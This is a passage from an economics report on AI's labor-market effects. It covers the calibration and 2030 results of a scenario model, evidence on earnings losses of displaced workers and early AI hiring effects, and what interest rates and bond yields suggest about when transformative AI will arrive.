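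The search discount for normal times comes from the same survey. Among unemployed people who found work, 19 percent of those from cognitive occupations moved to the other group, and 11 percent of those from the other group moved to cognitive occupations. The odds of moving were therefore 19/81, or 0.23, and 11/89, or 0.12. Stronger hiring in one group raises one of these odds and lowers the other in proportion, so multiplying them cancels the effect. The square root of the product is 0.17. In the model, a laid-off accountant who looks for work as an electrician is 17 percent as successful as an unemployed electrician who makes the same effort.

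The values of 0.08 and 0.04 have less support. Korinek and colleagues point out that only 10 percent of unemployed managers and professionals who find work leave cognitive occupations, compared with 28 percent of sales and office workers. Fitting the discount to managers and professionals alone would give about 0.09. Switching is also likely to be harder when many people try it at once. That makes 0.08 plausible, but no data support 0.04 in particular.

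The reinstatement ratio of 0.5 comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's decomposition of American labor demand between 1987 and 2017. They inferred the effects of automation and new tasks from changes in each industry's labor share instead of counting tasks. They removed the part of each change that wages and capital costs could explain, then attributed the remaining falls to automation and the remaining rises to new tasks. By this method, automation reduced labor demand by about 0.7 percent a year and new tasks raised it by about 0.35 percent, which gives the ratio of 0.5. Between 1947 and 1987 the two effects were almost equal, which implies a ratio close to 1.

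None of the scenarios uses a ratio of 1, although it would change the results a great deal. Keeping the substantial scenario's other values and assuming full employment, the model's equations give these labor shares for 2030:

| Reinstatement ratio | Labor share in 2030 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 54 percent |
| 0.25 | 56 percent |
| 0.5 | 58 percent |
| 1 | 61 percent |

At the early postwar ratio, then, the labor share would not fall at all.

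Wage rigidity has no agreed value. Among people who keep their jobs, base pay changes about once a year and is rarely cut. This suggests a rigidity near 0.9, at which only a tenth of the gap closes each year. New hires' pay, however, follows productivity almost one for one. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, arguing that a large, visible and permanent shock would overcome much of the usual resistance to pay cuts.

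The elasticity of capital supply is 3, half of a value that Moll, Rachel and Restrepo used for an economy that takes decades to adjust. This is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. Korinek and colleagues defend it by arguing that computing equipment takes only a year or two to build and that investors around the world finance it.

The starting labor share of 60 percent is a convention. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts workers' share of output at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The official series and the model define the share differently, so the gap does not prove the model wrong. But the starting share affects wages in the model. Each 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital initially lowers wages by two thirds of a percent if the labor share is 60 percent, and by almost 0.9 percent if it is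 53 percent.

### Results for 2030

| Outcome at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, relative to the no-AI path | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
| Labor share (60 percent without AI) | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
| Average wage, relative to the no-AI path | +0.7 percent | +2.1 percent | +9.7 percent |
| Cognitive wage | +0.4 percent | −0.3 percent | −11.5 percent |
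| Wage in all other occupations | +1.1 percent | +5.9 percent | +33.6 percent |
| Total labor income | +0.6 percent | +1.4 percent | +0.5 percent |
| Total capital income | +3.1 percent | +18.9 percent | +81.4 percent |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9 percent | 4.5 percent | 17.9 percent |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

The wage figures are relative to a no-AI path on which wages grow by about 1.7 percent a year, or 6 percent between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. A cognitive wage 0.3 percent below that path has still risen by almost 6 percent. Anthropic's public statement that knowledge workers' wages "don't rise" in the substantial scenario is therefore true only relative to the no-AI path. In the extreme scenario, cognitive wages fall by about 6 percent in absolute terms.

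Wages in other occupations rise because people must still do that work, and it becomes scarce relative to everything AI makes cheaper. This result depends on the model's assumption that there is no rapid progress in robots that could replace electricians or nurses.

Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Much of this disagreement depends on the elasticity of substitution. If AI helps a worker do a task twice as fast, the cost of the task halves. With an elasticity of 0.5, demand for the task then rises by about 40 percent, so firms need about 30 percent fewer workers for it. If the elasticity were above one, demand would more than double and firms would hire more people.

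The model also leaves out consumer demand. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that workers who lose their income would spend less, which could cause further economic damage. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't produce this feedback. The omission matters little when unemployment is 4.6 percent, but at 11.9 percent the model's output gain is probably too high unless government spending or lower interest rates make up for the lost demand.

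Almost all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027, so current employment data are consistent with all of them. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports Korinek's view that the next year or two will show how fast capability, adoption and productivity gains are growing, though other economic shocks could obscure the early signs.

### A smaller share of a larger economy

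In the extreme scenario, the fall in the labor share and the rise in output almost cancel out (0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60), so labor's total income barely changes. The rounded figures give a tiny fall, but the paper's table shows a rise of 0.5 percent.

Workers' total income is stable, but a large amount of it shifts from cognitive workers to other workers. If output without AI is 100, cognitive workers receive 37.4 and other workers 22.6. In the extreme scenario, the cognitive wage is 11.5 percent lower and there are 21.5 percent fewer cognitive jobs, which reduces the group's wage bill by 31 percent, to about 26. The other group's wage bill rises to about 34, because its wages are a third higher and more people work in it. Owners of capital receive almost all of the additional 32 units of output.

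Restoring the cognitive group's income would take almost 12 of those units, or about 9 percent of the larger GDP. The country could afford this, since its total gain is nearly three times the group's loss. But Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

The stable total depends on the values chosen for this scenario, especially the elasticity of capital supply. Korinek and colleagues rerun the model with other elasticities. The last column of the table shows the labor share multiplied by output in each run.

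| Elasticity of capital supply | Average wage, substantial | Average wage, extreme | Labor share, extreme | Total labor income, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6 percent | −9.2 percent | 41.2 percent | −17 percent |
| 3 | +2.1 percent | +9.7 percent | 45.2 percent | about 0 |
| 6 | +3.7 percent | +18.3 percent | 46.9 percent | +7 percent |
| Unlimited | +5.6 percent | +30.1 percent | 49.1 percent | +17 percent |

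By interpolation between these runs, the average wage falls below the no-AI path in both scenarios if the elasticity is below about 1.6, roughly half the chosen value. Whether AI raises or lowers the average wage by 2030 therefore depends on a judgment about how fast the world can finance and build computing equipment.

Labor income can also fall when AI is only moderately productive. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that replace workers without saving much money. To illustrate this, Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's capability, adoption and productivity gain with the extreme scenario's automation share, search discount and lack of new tasks, and set the capital elasticity at 1. Output is 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, but labor income falls by 4.3 percent of no-AI output, or about 7 percent of what workers would have earned.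 Compensating the cognitive group would take 84 percent of the economy's gain. Workers as a group are worse off even though the labor share is about 52 percent, well above the extreme scenario's 45 percent.

Wage rigidity mainly affects whether the cognitive group's loss comes through lower wages or unemployment. If pay adjusts immediately in the extreme scenario, the cognitive wage falls by 42 percent and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. With a rigidity of 0.9, the cognitive wage is 2.8 percent above the no-AI path, but unemployment in the group reaches 24 percent. The group's total pay falls by about 43 percent with flexible wages and 27 percent with rigid ones. Rigid pay limits the total loss because firms' demand for cognitive work doesn't respond much to the wage, but the loss then falls on the unemployed. In the substantial scenario, raising the rigidity from 0.5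 to 0.9 increases cognitive unemployment only from 4.5 to 5.4 percent.

The model can't show how much one worker loses after a layoff, a question on which studies that follow individual workers are better evidence.

### A survey of American adults

Korinek and colleagues also commissioned a survey of 10,980 American adults in August 2026. Respondents gave their views on five inputs to the model and were not asked about growth or wages. The economists then ran the model on each person's answers.

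| Input or result for 2030 | Median | Middle half of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 44 percent | 20 to 59 percent |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 40 percent | 22 to 61 percent |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 47 percent | 25 to 65 percent |
| Productivity gain per instance | 55 percent | 9 to 177 percent |
| Time for a displaced worker to find a job in a new occupation | 8 months | 5 to 20 months |
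| Output above the no-AI path | 8.6 percent | 3 to 19 percent |
| Labor share | 57.2 percent | 55 to 59 percent |
| Cognitive wage, relative to the no-AI path | +0.6 percent | −2 to +7 percent |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 4.6 percent | 3 to 8 percent |

The median output gain is close to the substantial scenario's 8.3 percent. But half of the respondents' answers imply a gain below 3 percent or above 19 percent, so the median describes Americans' expectations poorly. Anthropic rounds the median up to 10 percent on its public page and adds that about one in ten respondents holds views in line with the extreme scenario.

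The survey-based runs' agreement with the substantial scenario is weak support for that scenario. The runs use its reinstatement ratio, wage rigidity and capital elasticity for every respondent, because the survey did not ask about them. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions about 2030. The productivity question was about tasks that suit today's AI, but the model uses the answers as productivity gains for 2030.

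The capability estimate also depends heavily on the question asked. Respondents judged when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from writing business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The median answers from workers in cognitive occupations implied that AI would be able to do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030. But when the same workers were asked about their own jobs, their median answer was 27 percent of working hours. Using 27 percent would reduce the share of all work that AI can affect from 44 to 17 percent and cut the productivity gain by more than half.

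### Labor's share beyond 2030

The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, takes the extreme scenario as support for the view that a falling labor share need not make workers poorer. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) gives the arithmetic over ten years, starting from a labor share of 60 percent and growth of 2 percent a year without AI. If growth with AI is g, workers as a group break even when their share falls to

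60 × (1.02/(1 + g))^10 percent.

Labor's break-even share of GDP is 45 percent if growth is 5 percent a year and 28 percent if growth is 10 percent. Even if AI displaced three quarters of labor income and labor's share fell to 22.9 percent, a transfer of 5.3 percent of GDP would be enough to break even at 10 percent growth.

The arithmetic is correct, but it takes growth and the labor share as given. Both depend on the same technology, and in the so-so case the labor share can fall while output rises only slightly. Tabarrok accepts that redistribution would be very difficult if AI sharply reduced the labor share without speeding up growth.

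Tabarrok also ran the Anthropic Institute's code over ten years and found that only the modest scenario would require a net transfer to workers. Ten years is a long period for a model whose designers stopped at 2030 largely because it does not include robots. In the extreme scenario, rising pay outside cognitive work sustains labor's total income, but capable robots could end that rise within ten years.

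Tabarrok argues that Korinek and colleagues are too pessimistic about the transfer of 9 percent of GDP. Part of the adjustment would happen as accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead, although Tabarrok concedes that this would do little by 2030. Governments could also move taxes from labor to consumption. With a labor share of 45 percent, workers would pay about 45 cents of each dollar of consumption tax, so each dollar moved would save them 55 cents. Moving taxes worth 5 percent of GDP would save workers 2.75 percent of GDP. However, much of that would go to people whose wages had already risen, and a cut in labor tax does nothing for someone with no earnings.

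Tabarrok gives two historical examples of rapid compensation. American unemployment benefits in 2020 were about 2.5 percent of GDP, and Britain's payment to slaveowners after abolition was roughly 5 percent. Both were temporary and smaller than 9 percent, whereas cognitive workers would need support every year until they found comparable work.

In the longer run, the labor share could approach zero. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy in which AI can do all work, physical as well as mental, given enough computing power. Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, so this analysis is not fully independent of the company either. In the simplest version, every kind of work is essential to growth, and output eventually becomes

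Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from each unit. Workers earn A × H in total, and their share is H/(Q + H). If Q grows from the same size as H to 99 times as large, the labor share falls from 50 to 1 percent while total wages stay the same. Pay can't exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker.

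In Restrepo's wider model, people may keep doing some work, possibly including hospitality, crafts and live performance, because growth does not depend on it. But the cost of automating a job still limits its pay, so this work does not keep the labor share from falling.

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI could do this work. A group of workers could always produce as they did before, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least what they would make that way. The proof assumes that labor and computing power are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if production also needs another scarce input, such as land or energy, because workers would then compete with AI firms for it. Existing machines create a similar problem, which is why wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations once machines can use the economy's capital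 without workers.

How wages change during the transition depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a task only when it becomes cheap enough, and total wages rise smoothly. If computing power is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, pay in an occupation can drop suddenly when AI learns the occupation's last remaining task. The Anthropic Institute model is closer to the second case because it fixes the amount of automation in advance, however scarce capital becomes. This helps explain why scarce capital lowers wages in that model but supports them in Restrepo's.

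Whether labor's share of income approaches zero depends on what AI can do. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect labor to keep a lasting share if AI remains a tool that needs human operators. If AI can do every essential task alone, computers and robots become the scarce input and their share of income rises toward 100 percent. Ownership of capital is much more concentrated than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, American income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and public stock ownership more than 0.9. A falling labor share would therefore tend to increase inequality even if total wages held steady. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that influence over the future could become concentrated even if labor's share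 stays above zero.

Restrepo's result has no date, but the paper's estimates allow a rough calculation. The world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second, and a human brain perhaps 10^16 to 10^18. Matching eight billion brains would require 16 to 23 doublings of today's computing power. That would take 33 to 46 years if computing power doubled every two years, or 8 to 11 years if it doubled every six months. Six months is the recent doubling time for leading AI systems, but it is probably too fast for all the world's computers. Restrepo's formula implies that labor would still receive about half of all income at that point, if replacing a worker takes as much computing power as these estimates assign to a brain.

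## What displaced workers lose: evidence from past job losses and early AI data

Workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs earn less on average than comparable workers for many years afterward. Economists have measured this displacement loss by following people through tax and social insurance records. But their data come from past recessions, factory layoffs and import competition, so applying the results to AI requires further assumptions.

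### Workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) became the model for later research. They used quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986 for a 5 percent sample of Pennsylvania's workers, and selected people who had spent at least six years at one firm. To separate layoffs from resignations and dismissals for poor work, they focused on people who left firms whose employment had fallen more than 30 percent below its late-1970s peak. They compared these people with long-serving workers who kept their jobs through 1986.

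Six years after leaving their jobs, displaced workers still earned less than expected, by 25 percent of their old pay. The loss barely shrank after the third year. Their earnings had started to fall about three years before they left, partly because of temporary layoffs, so measuring losses only against pay in the last year before separation would have made the estimate almost 50 percent smaller.

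The estimated loss also depends on the comparison group. It was about 20 percent smaller when Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers with people who stayed at the same shrinking firms, because those who stayed had also fallen behind other workers. The study also excluded anyone who went a full calendar year without wages in Pennsylvania. About 20 percent of the long-serving workers who left their firms never earned a wage in the state again. Some had retired or moved away, but if many were jobless, the 25 percent estimate understates the average loss.

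In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Davis and von Wachter used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to track workers' earnings nationwide for up to 20 years after a layoff. Their main sample was men aged 50 or younger who had worked for at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees, and who lost their jobs when the firm cut at least 30 percent of its workforce. They compared these men with similar men who stayed with their employers that year and the next two. In the first year, men displaced during an expansion lost 25 percent of their previous earnings, and men displaced during a recession lost 39 percent. Ten to 20 years later, the losses were still about 10 percent for men displaced during an expansion and 15 to 20 percent for men displaced during a recession.

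The average total loss over 20 years, discounted at 5 percent a year, equals 1.7 years of previous earnings for men and 1.5 for women. The loss rises steeply with the unemployment rate at the time of the layoff, as these figures for men show.

| Unemployment rate in the year of the layoff | Loss, in years of previous earnings | Loss, as a share of what the worker would have earned |
|---|---|---|
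| Below 5 percent | 1.1 | 10 percent |
| 5 to 5.9 percent | 1.6 | 11 percent |
| 6 to 6.9 percent | 1.6 | 11 percent |
| 7 to 7.9 percent | 2.1 | 14 percent |
| 8 percent or more | 2.8 | 20 percent |

Employers may choose to lay off people whose pay would have stagnated anyway, which would inflate the estimated loss. To check this, von Wachter and other colleagues compared everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including those who kept their jobs, with everyone at other firms, and got very similar results. The estimate is more sensitive to the choice of comparison group. It falls by about a quarter if that group includes people who left their employers for other reasons.

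### Workers who change occupation

The lasting losses fall mainly on people who change occupation. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* (Huckfeldt 2022) used a survey that followed American families from 1968 to 1997 to compare displaced workers with people who had not lost a job in the past ten years. Workers who changed occupation initially earned 42 percent less and were still about 10 percent behind after ten years. Those who found work in their old occupation initially earned 21 percent less, but the gap was 6 percent a year later and then disappeared.

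Huckfeldt also studied about 25,000 displaced Americans who had found full-time work again. Those who moved to a lower-paying occupation took a weekly pay cut about 13 percentage points deeper than those who stayed in the same occupation, while those who moved to a higher-paying one did no worse than those who stayed. Between 46 and 67 percent of people displaced outside recessions had changed occupation, depending on how finely the survey divides occupations. The share was 3 to 4 percentage points higher for people displaced in recessions.

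These comparisons don't prove that changing occupation causes the loss. People who fail to find work in their old field may have weaker skills or live in places with fewer jobs, and might have done badly in any occupation. A modeler can reasonably use 10 percent as the average long-run loss among people who switch, but a typical worker forced to switch by AI might lose more or less.

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, link these losses to technology. They used online job advertisements to measure how much each occupation's computer and software requirements grew between 2007 and 2017. Displaced workers lost the most earnings in occupations where these requirements grew fastest, and people who changed occupations accounted for this pattern. Braxton and Taska suggest that these people no longer had the skills their old occupation required.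 They attribute 45 percent of the earnings decline after job loss to technological change. Their measure captures jobs that continued to exist but required new skills. AI could reduce this kind of loss by making software easier to use, but it could still cause larger losses by eliminating jobs.

### Regions exposed to Chinese imports

When many people in one place lose their jobs, those who keep theirs may also suffer. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) studies this by comparing 722 American commuting zones (areas where people both live and work) between 1990 and 2007. Some zones faced much more Chinese competition than others because they specialized in different industries. To rule out changes in American demand as the cause, the economists used China's sales to eight other rich countries to predict American imports from China in each industry.

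An extra $1,000 of imports per worker reduced the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points and average weekly pay by about 0.8 percent. Pay fell mainly outside manufacturing, probably because displaced workers competed for other local jobs and had less to spend. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), by the same economists, found that employment and income in the hardest-hit zones were still depressed in 2019, although import growth had leveled off around 2010.

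This and the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, in which wages outside cognitive occupations rise by a third, could both be true, though they appear to conflict. Comparing regions shows only how exposed places fare relative to others and leaves out gains that reach the whole country. For example, AI could make electricians scarce nationally while pay for other work still falls in a city that depends on office jobs.

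### Do these losses transfer to AI?

Most of the classic evidence comes from industrial layoffs, whereas AI mainly affects office and professional work. Some past results suggest that office workers would lose less. In Pennsylvania, five years after losing their jobs, workers displaced from finance and services were earning $2,530 a year less than expected, compared with $11,200 less for workers from primary metals. *Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Song, 2014), a study of individual workers exposed to Chinese imports, found that high-wage workers changed employers with minimal losses, while low-wage workers lost much more.

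High-wage workers could escape import competition because other industries still needed them. An accountant from a closed furniture factory could do the same work for a hospital, but not if AI does the accounting in both places. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) matched patents to workers' earnings and found that labor-saving technologies predict lower earnings for all kinds of workers. Technologies that make labor more productive mainly hurt older and highly paid workers, even though employment and total pay in the occupation rise. Kogan and colleagues explain this with a model that assumes some skills are specific to an older technology and lose value when a new one arrives. High pay may therefore protect workers less from AI than it did from imports.

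AI could also displace many people at the same time. In Davis and von Wachter's linear fit, each additional percentage point of unemployment adds 0.23 years of previous earnings to the loss. At 11.9 percent unemployment, as in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the loss would be about 3.2 years of previous earnings. This extrapolation is weak because unemployment was never that high in the years they studied and explains only about a quarter of the year-to-year variation in losses. The true loss could be larger because jobs that AI takes over may not return as they do after a recession. It could be smaller if other occupations grow quickly, which rarely happens in a recession.

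Displacement studies are least useful for people who never get hired. The studies include only workers who have held a job for years, and a graduate who cannot find a first job has no previous earnings to compare. The closest substitute is research on people who start work during a recession. Huckfeldt cites evidence that their earnings stay low for years and that almost half of their initial pay gap comes from starting in a lower-paying occupation. Entry-level hiring usually recovers after a recession, so these estimates may be too low if AI permanently reduces such hiring.

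### Early evidence on AI and employment

So far, the clearest signs of an AI effect on employment are in the hiring of young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records for a fixed group of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI and divides them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

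The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because more people left. Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9 percent, since growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline, so the gap doesn't mean that 19 percent of these young people are out of work. Many of those affected may instead have taken a worse job than they would otherwise have had, and missed the experience the better job would have given them.

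Several findings suggest that AI is the cause. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, and the gap has kept growing since July 2025, when it was 15 percent and interest rates were long past their peak. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates hardly changes the result. But adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the estimated difference between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 to 9 percentage points. With further adjustments for interest rates and remote work, the difference is 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. A weak job market for all graduates could explain this. AI could also explain it if AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college, in which case adjusting for the share of graduates would remove part of AI's effect.

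Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the payroll study that reported a 16 percent decline, reject the AI explanation. They point out that exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and that the recent gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge both problems and describe their results as early indicators rather than causal estimates. But they reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline is more than a correction. According to an overview from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar declines in hiring in the United States and Britain.

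Danish data show no such effect. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys about AI chatbots to official records of earnings and hours. They compared changes over time between groups of workers and workplaces that differed in chatbot use, and ruled out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent after two years. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, used surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and found the same for early-career jobs. According to a University of Chicago summary, workers who adopted chatbots tended to move into higher-paying occupations, but there were too few of them to change average earnings.

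The Danish design is better for isolating the effect of adoption than a comparison of occupations, but it would miss any change that affects adopters and non-adopters equally, such as a fall in hiring across a whole occupation. The two-year window also ends before AI agents could do long tasks on their own. A null result for the chatbots of 2024 is therefore good evidence about those tools, but little evidence about AI that can do whole jobs.

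Evidence from France resembles the American pattern. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment. Comparing occupations controls for a slump that affects all young workers equally, but not for other causes that affect the exposed occupations, such as weak demand for technology services.

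In Canada, youth hiring fell in jobs with little exposure to AI as well as in more exposed ones. This suggests a more general cause, although AI could still have had a small additional effect. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring.

The largest estimate of missing jobs is the hardest to attribute to AI. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to people never being hired and names AI as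 a possible cause. But the shortfall also includes the effects of other changes since the pandemic, such as higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology. Few firms used AI for much of their work in early 2023, so something else probably started the decline.

### A pay cut for workers who switch

In the Anthropic Institute's model, workers who switch occupation earn the full new wage at once, a simplification that Korinek and colleagues acknowledge. Earlier standard models of unemployment had a similar weakness. Davis and von Wachter tested several, and even the one with the largest income losses produced less than a quarter of the losses they observed.

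The table shows roughly what difference it would make if workers who change occupations because of AI earned 10 or 20 percent less than the going wage in their new occupation, with everything else in the model unchanged. In the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 4 percent by 2030. Allowing for those who become unemployed, about 1.7 of every 100 workers end up in other occupations because of AI. In the extreme scenario, about 5 of every 100 do.

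| Outcome in 2030 | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Pay after switching, full new wage (no-AI path = 100) | 106 | 134 |
| Pay after switching, 10 percent loss | 95 | 120 |
| Pay after switching, 20 percent loss | 85 | 107 |
| Total labor income, full new wage | +1.4 percent | +0.5 percent |
| Total labor income, 10 percent loss | +1.2 percent | −0.2 percent |
| Total labor income, 20 percent loss | +1.0 percent | −0.8 percent |

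In the substantial scenario, the cut turns a 6 percent raise for these workers into a loss of 5 to 15 percent but barely changes total labor income. A model can therefore estimate total labor income almost correctly and still be wrong about whether displaced workers gain or lose. In the extreme scenario, the cut also turns a gain in total labor income into a loss.

Even these figures may be too favorable, because displacement studies compare displaced workers with similar workers who kept their old jobs, not with established workers in the new occupation. In the extreme scenario, people who keep cognitive jobs earn 88.5. If those who switch earn 10 to 20 percent less, their pay is 71 to 80, and total labor income falls by 2.2 to 2.6 percent. But pay that low is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage of workers in the growing occupations. How much switchers would earn depends on how quickly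 former office workers become useful in those occupations, which neither the model nor evidence from past layoffs can settle.

The calculation also treats everyone who moves as an experienced worker. If employers adjust mainly by hiring fewer graduates, as the American and French data suggest, many people affected never lose a job. They start their careers in a different occupation and have no old skills to abandon, so the 10 to 20 percent range may not apply to them.

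### Household wealth

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models an economy in which households differ in skill and wealth and can protect themselves against losing their skills only by saving. Automation replaces low-skilled work and makes high-skilled work more valuable, while households with capital receive part of the profits. In the model, a low-skilled household with substantial wealth is therefore partly protected from a pay cut, unlike one that lives from paycheck to paycheck.

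The results depend heavily on whether AI makes it easier or harder for low-skilled workers to become high-skilled. Bayraktar tries three assumptions about this effect rather than using a causal estimate, holding the amount of automation and all other parameters constant. Without automation, consumption in the model is 1.25.

| Effect of automation on moving into high-skilled work | High-skilled share of households | Total consumption | Change from no automation |
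|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 69 percent | 1.16 | −7 percent |
| None | 50 percent | 0.89 | −29 percent |
| Harder | 31 percent | 0.61 | −51 percent |

All three outcomes are worse than no automation because this version is a deliberate stress test, with strong displacement and old equipment that quickly becomes obsolete. Changing this one assumption almost doubles consumption, and that difference between the rows is more informative than their levels.

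In a more favorable version, with larger productivity gains and less displacement, total consumption is 18 percent higher than without automation and the capital stock is 63 percent larger. But low-skilled households with little wealth consume 17 percent less, because their labor income is 26 percent lower and they own too little capital to make up for it. High-skilled households with equally little wealth consume 7 percent more, so low wealth hurts most when a household's work is exposed to automation.

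The model compares two fully adjusted economies and does not follow the same households from one to the other, so it leaves out the years in which a laid-off worker uses up savings while looking for a job. It also assumes that AI mainly replaces low-skilled work, while in the Anthropic Institute's scenarios AI replaces cognitive work. Professionals are more likely to have savings, but a 24-year-old graduate who cannot find a first job may have none.

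## What asset prices say about arrival and loss together

Forecasting surveys provide evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, and wage records provide evidence about what people will lose. Asset prices depend on both, because investors care how likely an event is and how much richer or poorer it would make them. Investors also have a stronger reason than survey respondents to think carefully, because they lose money when they misjudge the future.

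### Expected growth and interest rates

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. The real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, then has to rise until enough people are willing to lend. In the standard model,

r = ρ + γg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ the discount rate, γ relative risk aversion and g the expected growth of consumption. With a discount rate of 1 percent, a γ of 1 and growth of 2 percent, the interest rate is 3 percent. If expected growth rises to 10 percent, the interest rate rises to 11 percent.

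A risk of extinction also discourages saving, so a yearly hazard h raises the rate to ρ + h + γg. Uncertainty about growth makes people save as a precaution, which lowers the rate by about γ²σ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, used long-term real interest rates to test forecasts of early arrival. They counted AI as transformative if it raised world growth above 30 percent a year or caused human extinction. Either prospect should raise these rates, but rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

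As a rough calculation, suppose AI raises consumption growth from 2 to 30 percent a year as soon as it arrives, with the same discount rate and γ as above. If the median arrival date is 24 years away, as in the expert panel's forecast, the 30-year real interest rate should be about 5.5 percent instead of 3. If it is 7 years away, the rate should be about 11 percent. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the actual yield on 30-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds at 2.7 percent in May 2026. In May 2023, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) put the 30-year real rate at 1.6 percent. The rise is in the predicted direction, but government borrowing and monetary policy could also explain it.

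Some data support the link between growth and interest rates. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow and colleagues, 2023) compares yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with later economic growth, and finds that higher yields preceded faster growth. It finds similar results using 30 years of professional forecasts for 89 countries. The bond comparison has few independent observations because its 20-year periods overlap, and none of the data include growth near 30 percent.

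Chow and colleagues prefer bonds to stocks as a guide because the effect of AI on stock prices is ambiguous. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises interest rates, which makes each dollar of future profit worth less today. A risk of extinction lowers stock prices further.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of growth on interest rates depends on what people can buy. If growth only gives people more of what they already have, an extra dollar soon loses most of its value to them. But if it also brings new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, an extra dollar could remain valuable and people would have good reason to save. Interest rates could then be low even when people expect fast growth.

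### Bond yields around AI model releases

Many things besides AI affect interest rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) try to isolate AI's influence by studying how bond yields move around news about AI. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. For each date, they track yields on US government bonds from 30 trading days before the release to 30 days after.

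Yields fell and stayed lower for about six weeks. At some maturities, the average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some models.

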